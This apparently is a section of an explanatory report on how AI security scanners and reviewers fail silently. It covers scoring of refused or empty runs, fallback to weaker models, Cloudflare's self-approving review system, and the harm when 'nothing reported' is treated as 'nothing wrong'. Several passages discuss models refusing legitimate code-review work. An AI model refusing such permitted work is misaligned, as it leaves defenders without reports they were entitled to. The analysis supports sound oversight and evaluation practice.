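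*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated attacks, counts a response as a refusal only if the model clearly doesn't attempt the task, for example if it returns only generic safety guidance. The researchers found 6 refusals in 648 runs (0.93%) of the exploit-writing stages, and none in the stages for gathering and filtering weaknesses. They infer that the reported failures came from wrong answers, not from safety policies. But an answer that engages with the task and then stays vague would count as a failed attempt, so the refusal rate is low partly because the definition is strict.

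The two rates also come from different tasks and models, so the gap between 12.2% and 0.93% doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone.

In Semgrep's April test, a miss means that the model named a different function or type of bug. General advice that names neither doesn't clearly fit that label or NULL, so whoever scores it has to make a judgement call.

Some researchers have an AI judge sort the failures. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably 18 models do basic tasks such as counting, Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer for each of 1,492 combinations of model and question and labelled the main cause and features of each. It classed 40% as near misses, and a second judge classed 32% that way. If judges disagree this much about whether a count was off by one, their labels for reluctance are probably even less reliable. The researchers also note that they didn't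 label correct answers, so they can't say whether hedging is more common in wrong ones. In scanning too, vague wording in a failed answer isn't a sign of refusal if the model's successful answers are just as vague.

### A clean report from a fallback model

Suppose a scan requests Claude Fable 5.2, but a check flags the file, and Opus 4.8 reviews it instead and reports that it's clean. The answer is complete and in the right format. The answering model's name shows which model reviewed the file, but only if the harness saved it.

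Repeating the scan could make the result more misleading. If something in the file triggered the check, it will probably trigger it again, and four clean reports from Opus 4.8 could be mistaken for four clean reports from Fable. Asking about the bug directly may cause another fallback, because that question describes a vulnerability even more explicitly than the original request. If the customer can get vetted access, a run with it would show what the stronger model finds in the file.

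The clean report is still a verdict, but it comes from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable. Opus 4.8 found 14.3% of the known permission flaws in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), so its clean report is weak evidence that the code has no such flaw. The run counts as missing data when measuring Fable's ability, but as a miss when deciding whether to buy access to Fable under its ordinary rules, because an ordinary customer would get the same report.

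### A model without attack material

A developer can also limit a model's ability during training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

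Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the security content had entered through the general training data and the tasks that the model later practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. In the test, an agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to take control of the program.

The 9.5-point drop looks like lost ability. The model can score lower without refusing anything, and its failures would look like ordinary wrong answers. Anyone can run the released weights on their own machine, without a provider. The difference remains even though the test already gives the model a hint and three attempts.

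A user can't tell which failures the cuts caused. The released model failed 19% of the tasks and the uncut version failed 9.5%, so about half of the released model's failures would probably have happened anyway. Identifying the other half requires a comparison with the uncut version, which Moonshot ran on an internal benchmark that, as Maier notes, outsiders can't check. Neither Constantin nor Maier reports how many tasks the model refused, so some of its failures may have been refusals.

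The result may not hold for scanning, because the test measures how well the model builds attacks. Removing that material may have reduced its ability to find and explain flaws by more or less than its ability to build attacks.

### Three scores for the same runs

Testers also have to decide how to score a run that produced no answer. *Will It Mythos?* contains two examples. GPT 5.5 Pro had found two bugs when it used up its $100 budget after four of the nine cases. Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model ran on the blogger's own server software, which kept crashing. The model completed seven cases and found three bugs, then found another bug while the blogger was adjusting the software so the two failed cases would finish.

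The table scores these results under three conventions. GPT 5.5, which completed all nine cases, is there for comparison.

| Convention | GPT 5.5 Pro | Gemma 4 (mixture-of-experts) | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed cases only | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Unanswered cases count as misses | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| The extra attempt counts too | 2 of 9 (22%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

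GPT 5.5 Pro ranks first under one scoring convention and last under the others. The blogger acknowledges that it tops the published ranking only because the money ran out before it had run all nine cases. Two Qwen models also rank higher than they should because they didn't complete every case. If GPT 5.5 Pro had run all nine, it could have found anywhere from two to seven bugs, and neither 50% nor 22% is an estimate of what it would have scored.

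Gemma's extra attempt is harder to judge. Repeating a crashed run seems fair, because the model never got to answer, but the blogger reports that the crashes gave Gemma several tries while other models had one. The blogger suspects that the others would also have done better with a few more tries. This is very likely, because most successes on HoF-Bench appeared in only some of the four passes. If the extra attempt completed one of the two missing cases, Gemma's score for completed cases would also rise, to 4 of 8, tying it with GPT 5.5 Pro for first place.

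With one run per bug and only nine bugs, small changes in the scoring rules matter more than any real difference between the models. The blogger calls the data sparse and says it isn't proof of anything.

### What other tests do with unanswered runs

Published practice varies widely.

| Test | Treatment of runs with no usable answer |
|---|---|
| *PentestEval* | Reruns refusals and leaves them out of the ability score |
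| David and Gervais | Count only completed runs |
| Semgrep, April 2026 | Puts empty and refused answers under one label, separate from misses |
| HoF-Bench | Keeps them in the total, where they lower recall |
| *The LALA Benchmark* | Scores them zero and publishes the number for each model |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Counts them as failures and publishes how much each type affects the score |

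Semgrep gives refusals and empty answers a separate label, NULL, so readers can calculate a score with or without them. On the FreeBSD function, DeepSeek R1 named the right function in four runs, gave a wrong answer in one and produced three NULLs. Its score is 50% if the NULLs count as misses and 80% if they are excluded. Because refusals and empty answers share a label, readers can't tell from the table whether security-related refusals lowered the model's score.

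HoF-Bench promises "full failure accounting", but the paper gives no count of unanswered runs, and its main score hides some of them. A model gets credit for a bug if it finds it in at least one of four passes, so an empty pass lowers the score only if the model would have found the bug in that pass and in none of the others.

Unanswered runs could also distort the difficulty ratings that Simecek and colleagues estimate for each CVE. If a provider blocked a file every time, the bug in it would get a very high difficulty rating, even if the model could have recognised it easily.

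Some benchmarks don't report how many runs went unanswered. Semgrep's August comparison, for example, gives precision, recall and, for most models, cost. Mythos matched 20 of the 144 confirmed flaws (13.9%) and ranked 15th of 17 configurations on recall. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, so it warns that it can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. It also found that the recall of GPT-5.6 Sol varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. Without a count of refused and empty runs, readers can't tell whether Mythos classified the other 124 flaws as harmless or gave no answer for some of them.

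### Whether an unanswered run is a miss

Reporting unanswered runs separately is most useful when measuring what a model can do. Counting an empty answer as wrong understates the model's ability. It also makes changes over time hard to interpret, because a score can rise when a developer loosens the model's safeguards, even if the model is no better at the task.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 1.9% of its attempts and Fable 5.2 in 0.6%. Counting the refusals as correct would raise their scores by 4.5 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. These increases are larger than the refusal rates because the score appears to require a correct answer in all four attempts, so a model can lose credit for a whole group of questions through one refusal. Someone who saw only the combined scores might mistake the drop in refusals for better reasoning.

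One argument for counting unanswered runs as misses is that the user gets a report without the vulnerability either way. *Humanity's First Exam* counts refusals as failures in its main score for a similar reason, arguing that models shouldn't refuse basic, harmless tasks. A request to review one's own code is less clearly harmless because the provider can't verify who owns the code, but that doesn't help a defender who gets no answer.

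Excluding unanswered runs also rewards models for not answering, as GPT 5.5 Pro's first place shows. The missing runs are rarely a random sample. Long files are the most likely to exceed a time limit, and some users report that login and network code triggers safety checks. In the second LALA experiment, 757 of the Ministral reasoning model's 2,131 answers failed (36%), so a score based only on the rest would have covered less than two thirds of the test. David and Gervais include a model in their results only after it has completed the whole set-up, so a model that refused every task would have been missing from their table instead of at the bottom.

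For a team choosing a scanner, the better main score counts unanswered runs as misses, because it reflects what the team would get. A separate count of unanswered runs is still worth publishing, since a miss caused by a token limit is much easier to fix than one caused by a lack of ability. *The LALA Benchmark* and *Humanity's First Exam* publish both, though neither is a security test.

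## Why an empty answer is dangerous in automated review

In a benchmark, a run with no answer costs the model a few points. Where software decides whether a change may go into a product, the same run can let a vulnerability through. This takes four steps:

1. Software reads the result of the scan and acts on it.
2. The software treats "nothing reported" as "nothing wrong".
3. Nobody sees that the model call failed.
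4. The code goes ahead, and no later check catches the flaw.

An empty answer does harm only if all four steps happen, so a team can prevent the harm by stopping whichever step is easiest to stop. But each step looks like sensible engineering on its own, so it is easy to combine all four by accident.

### A reviewer that posts its own approvals

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives detailed evidence on the first two steps. It describes a system that Cloudflare's own engineers use. When an engineer proposes a change, up to seven AI reviewers examine it, each covering its own subject, such as security or performance. Another model, the coordinator, merges their findings and makes a decision. If the decision is favourable, the system records the approval itself. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, it completed 131,246 reviews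 of 48,095 proposed changes, in a median time of 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review.

The rules are designed to favour approval. The coordinator approves a change with no findings, and usually approves one with a single warning. It withholds approval when several warnings together suggest a risk, and blocks the change only for a critical finding or a danger to live systems.

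A missing finding matters even more when the system reviews the same change again. The coordinator receives its earlier findings and must repeat every one that is still unfixed. If it leaves one out, the system treats the problem as fixed and closes the discussion about it. If a second review broke off after repeating two of three open findings, the system would treat the third as fixed even though nobody had touched the code. Cloudflare's system retries answers that hit the token limit, which makes this less likely, and it may have other protections that the company doesn't describe.

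The third step is easy because most reviews contain no security findings. Cloudflare's security reviewer produced 11,985 findings in the month, so at least nine reviews in ten had none. Only 484 findings were critical, about one for every 270 reviews. An engineer who gets no security warning therefore has no reason to suspect a fault. A chart of monthly findings would show if the security reviewer had stopped working completely, but probably not if it had failed in one review out of twenty.

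Cloudflare put a good deal of work into failed calls.

| What goes wrong | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A reviewer produces no output for 60 seconds | Stops it and marks it as an error |
| A reviewer runs for more than 5 minutes (10 for code quality) | Stops it |
| The reviewers together take more than 25 minutes | Stops all that are still running |
| The answer hits the token limit | Tries again |
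| The provider is overloaded or limits requests | Switches to an older model of the same family, if there is one |
| The code is too long for the model | Doesn't switch, on the reasoning that another model has the same limit |

Cloudflare is right to mark a reviewer that returns nothing as an error, because this keeps the failure separate from a clean report. But it doesn't say what the coordinator decides when the security reviewer has failed permanently and the other six have found nothing. If the coordinator approves, all four steps are complete unless a human reviewer catches the flaw.

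The switch to an older model is also a fallback, but one the customer chose. Sonnet 4.5 replaces Claude Sonnet 4.6, the security reviewer's usual model, and the review then finishes normally.

### Letting code through or stopping it

When a check can't finish, the software around it must either let the code through, which is called failing open, or stop it, which is called failing closed. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which is right for a fire exit but wrong for a bank vault.

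A merge check that blocks a change only when the scanner reports a finding will let the change through when the scanner call doesn't complete, unless someone adds a rule for that case.

However, failing closed can block many changes just because a call failed. Suppose one call in ten comes back empty, failures are independent, and a change touches five files. The chance that at least one of the five calls fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so a strict check would block about two changes in five. If the harness retries each failed call once, the failure rate drops to 1% per file and 4.9% per change. Retrying doesn't help with a file that is too long for the model or that triggers the provider's safety check every time, so a person needs to review those files.

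An outage at the provider would stop every change in the company, so Cloudflare lets human reviewers override the system. If a reviewer writes "break glass" in a comment, the system approves the change whatever the AI found. It checks for the comment before the review starts, so an outage can't hold up an urgent repair. Engineers used the override 288 times in the month, on 0.6% of proposed changes, and Cloudflare logs each use. An override works well with a strict check when people need it this rarely, but if the check stopped 41% of changes, people would override it out of habit.

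Another design requires the reviewer to approve a change explicitly, so an empty answer can't count as approval. OneDev, a platform for storing and reviewing code, is an example. In *PR*, an issue report on OneDev's own site, jbauer (2026) describes adding an AI reviewer that used Mistral's Devstral model. Its only contribution to a proposed change was a comment reading "empty response". When the reviewer used an OpenAI model instead, it first approved the change or requested changes, as a separate action, and then added its comments. Devstral's empty response included no such action, so it left a visible notice but no approval.

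The cause remained unclear. jbauer doubted that a model with 123 billion parameters had nothing useful to offer, and suspected that OneDev was discarding the text when the model didn't also take an action. Robin Shen, who replied for the project, tried the same model through OpenRouter on some example changes, and it worked well. This makes a fault in the connecting software more likely than a lack of ability in the model, but they reached the model by different routes.

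The visible notice was also unreliable. In version 15.0.1, Mistral's service rejected a conversation that contained an empty message from the model, so the server logged an error instead of posting the comment. A later release brought the "empty response" comment back. By then OneDev's issue tracker had automatically marked the problem as solved because the build containing the fix had succeeded.

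### A thousand files, a hundred of them unread

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 files, 20 of which are vulnerable. In one pass, a scanner returns an empty answer for 100 files, and the harness records them as clean. Among the remaining files, the scanner finds half of the vulnerable ones and, for simplicity, raises no false alarms.

Overall recall is the model's recall on the files it read, multiplied by the share of all vulnerable files that it read. If the empty answers fall at random, they affect about 2 of the 20 vulnerable files, so overall recall is 0.5 × 18/20, or 45%. If they affect 8 of the 20, it is 0.5 × 12/20, or 30%.

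| | Empty answers fall at random | Empty answers take 8 vulnerable files |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable files that the model read | 18 | 12 |
| Vulnerable files found | 9 | 6 |
| Overall recall | 45% | 30% |
| Chance that an unread file is vulnerable | 2% | 8% |
| Chance that a file with a clean report is vulnerable | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The average file has a 2% chance of being vulnerable. If empty answers occur at random, they carry no information, so a file that gets one still has a 2% chance, while a real clean report lowers the chance to 1%. If empty answers cluster on vulnerable files, a file that gets one is four times as likely to be vulnerable as the average file, and about twelve times as likely as a file with a clean report. A harness that records both results as clean then groups the files most likely to be vulnerable with those least likely to be.

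The failure rate is 10% in both cases, so readers couldn't tell from it which one had happened. A list of the unread files would be more useful. In the clustered case, 14 flaws remain, 8 in the 100 unread files and 6 scattered over 894 others. Checking the unread files by hand could raise recall from 30% to as much as 70%.

The example probably overstates the loss of recall, because it assumes that the model would have found half the flaws in the unread files too. The files that cause failures may also be the hardest to judge. If the model would have found only 2 of the 8 flaws there and 8 of the 12 elsewhere, its overall recall would still be 50%, but leaving those files unread would lower it to 40%, not 30%.

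### Whether failures cluster in the files that matter

Clustering occurs only if the same files both fail more often and are vulnerable more often.

Long files are the clearest candidates for empty answers because they are more likely to exceed a context window or a time limit. Cloudflare had similar failures with very large changes. It used to pass the description of a change to its reviewer as part of a command, and in a small percentage of jobs the text was too long for the operating system to accept. But length doesn't explain every failure, since DeepSeek R1 also returned an empty answer when given a single function in Semgrep's test.

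Longer code also tends to contain more flaws, as the Cyber-JEV results on function length suggest.

Evidence that model providers' checks stop security-related code is mostly anecdotal, such as users' complaints about flagged login and network code. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how often its checks stop a file. Cloudflare assigns its full set of reviewers to any change, however small, if a file's path suggests logins or encryption. Using more reviewers adds calls that can fail, but it also gives more chances to notice a flaw.

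Some clustering is therefore likely, but its size is unknown. The figure of 8 files out of 20 is invented. Measuring the clustering would require counting empty answers separately for vulnerable and sound files, and HoF-Bench doesn't allow this because all its tasks contain a flaw. A team can get a rough idea from its own logs by comparing the length and subject of the unread files with those of the rest.

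### When the scan is only an extra check

When a team adds an AI scan to its existing checks, a missed bug leaves the code no worse off than it would have been without the scanner, as long as nobody changes their behaviour because of the scan.

Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of flaws without help. If the scan catches 30%, as in the clustered example, and the two fail independently, together they catch 72%. But if a green tick leads the reviewer to read less carefully, and the reviewer's own rate drops below about 43%, the two together catch fewer flaws than the reviewer did alone. With a scan that reads every file and catches 50%, the reviewer's rate could drop to 20% before the team was worse off. Empty answers therefore greatly reduce how far the reviewer's rate can fall before the scan does harm, and the reviewer can't allow for them without knowing about them. In practice the rate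 can fall even less, because people and models tend to miss some of the same difficult bugs.

Cloudflare does not report measuring whether human reviewers check code less carefully after the system approves it. The company says it built the system because engineers often waited hours for a first human review. Under that pressure, engineers are unlikely to treat the machine's approval as only an extra check for long.

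Some teams have no check besides the scan. In the 2026 survey discussed below, 9% of organisations still relied entirely on AI automation for their security testing.

### A reviewer that gets worse without an error

A harness can be written to check for empty answers, but it is much less likely to detect a reviewer that gets worse while every call succeeds. Claude Code got worse in this way in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

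| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | A 3% drop in one of Anthropic's tests |

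The changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents, but not the API, so a harness that called the model directly was unaffected. A nightly scanner built on the SDK would rarely sit idle for an hour, but it could well have been using the default effort setting.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first it struggled to tell them from the normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem. Wang (2026), in *Claude Code's Six-Week Silent Regression and CI Review*, points out that a developer who works with the tool all day notices when it starts forgetting things, while an automated reviewer keeps posting comments, only worse ones. Wang writes for Tenki, which sells a rival reviewer, but the advice to pin the model version and set the reasoning effort explicitly is sensible. Neither Wang nor Anthropic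 shows that any scan missed a vulnerability because of these changes.

Such a decline is hard to measure. To detect a drop in recall from 50% to 40% by the usual statistical standards, a team would need to scan nearly 400 known bugs before the change and nearly 400 different ones after it. Using the same bugs both times would reduce the number, but few teams have even a hundred.

The bug that deleted the model's reasoning, making it a worse reviewer, had also passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as Anthropic's tests. Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. The bug wasn't a vulnerability, and Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran either model.

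### What security teams report

Security teams do discover some of the bugs that automated tools miss. Cobalt surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners for its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), and 78% had experienced false negatives from automated tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) describes these as critical vulnerabilities that fully automated scanning tools missed. Cobalt sells penetration testing, much of it by human testers, so it gains from doubts about full automation.

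The 78% is the share of people who have ever learned of a miss, however many, not the rate at which tools miss flaws. To learn of a miss, they must have found the flaw some other way. The remaining 22% may have better tools, or may simply not know about their misses. The question also covers automated tools in general, including those that probe a running system, not just models that read source code. It doesn't separate wrong verdicts from scans that never finished.

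Answers to such surveys also depend on who gives them. In the same report, 57% of security leaders believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, while only 15% of the practitioners doing the work agreed.

The change in behaviour is better evidence than the 78%. The share of organisations that relied entirely on AI automation fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and 47% of respondents now prefer to combine automation with people. OODA Loop's *AI decline confidence in autonomous penetration testing falls* (2026), which dates the report to 25 June, adds that the tools produce false positives and can use up a budget quickly.

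### Whether false alarms are the worse problem

Many open-source maintainers would say they get too many reports, not too few. Poor reports, many written with AI, overwhelmed the curl project's bug bounty programme. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a report. At that rate, checking the 30 findings that survived clearbluejar's scan with Gemma would take 30 to 240 hours, and only one of them was a real defect.

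In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, a test of 2025 models, 82% of the vulnerabilities that Codex reported were false. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes projects that are completely stuck on sorting reports, with serious flaws mixed in among the poor ones. Those flaws stay unfixed while the reports sit unread, just as they would if no scanner had reported them.

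The burden is real but getting easier to reduce. Aniszczyk and colleagues saw report quality improve markedly a few months into 2026. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Chu, writing for the security vendor Cogent in *More vulnerabilities not more security*, observes that false alarms can overwhelm engineers, while missed flaws stay hidden until an attacker finds them. People complain about false alarms, so developers tune their scanners to produce fewer. Cloudflare, for example, tells its security reviewer to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and all its reviewers together averaged about 1.2 findings per review. Such rules are reasonable, since engineers soon ignore a reviewer that flags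 everything. But each rule adds another possible reason for an empty answer, and nobody complains as loudly about flaws that went unreported.

A scanner that flags more code catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. Recording a file as "not analyzed" when the model returns an empty answer avoids this trade-off, because it adds no false finding to anyone's queue. It adds work only if the harness stops the change or asks a person to look, and a team can limit that work by retrying first.

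### The Open Source Security Foundation's advice

In October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) published a free guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It encourages developers to start now with simple methods and any reasonably good model they have, instead of waiting for the best ones. It also warns against relying on a single scan, which will probably miss things that later runs would find.

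The guide recommends finding possible vulnerabilities in one step and confirming them in another, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws, much as DeepSeek R1 did with the OpenBSD one. It also tells developers to turn every fixed vulnerability into a conventional test or rule. These checks give the same result every time and don't depend on a model answering.

OpenSSF advises repeating the scan, using several approaches, until the runs no longer find anything useful. This rule is riskier in an automated setting because a scanner that has begun to fail also finds nothing useful. If a provider retires the model after the third pass, or starts blocking the account's requests, the fourth and fifth passes will come back empty, and a script that follows the rule will stop as if no bugs were left. Using several different models makes this less likely, since they would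 all have to fail at once. The script should also count a pass towards stopping only if its calls completed.

An empty answer can also be mistaken for a clean result after a repair. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, cautions against presuming that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, and cites PatchBench, a test on C and C++ code in which the best agent solved 59% of the tasks. A team that has one model write a fix and another check it may be checking an incomplete fix about half the time, at least for flaws as hard as those in PatchBench. If the check comes back empty and the software treats this as "no longer vulnerable", it will close the report on a flaw that is still there, and the next person to look at the list of known problems won't find it. OpenSSF wants automated tests and a human review before anyone merges such a fix.
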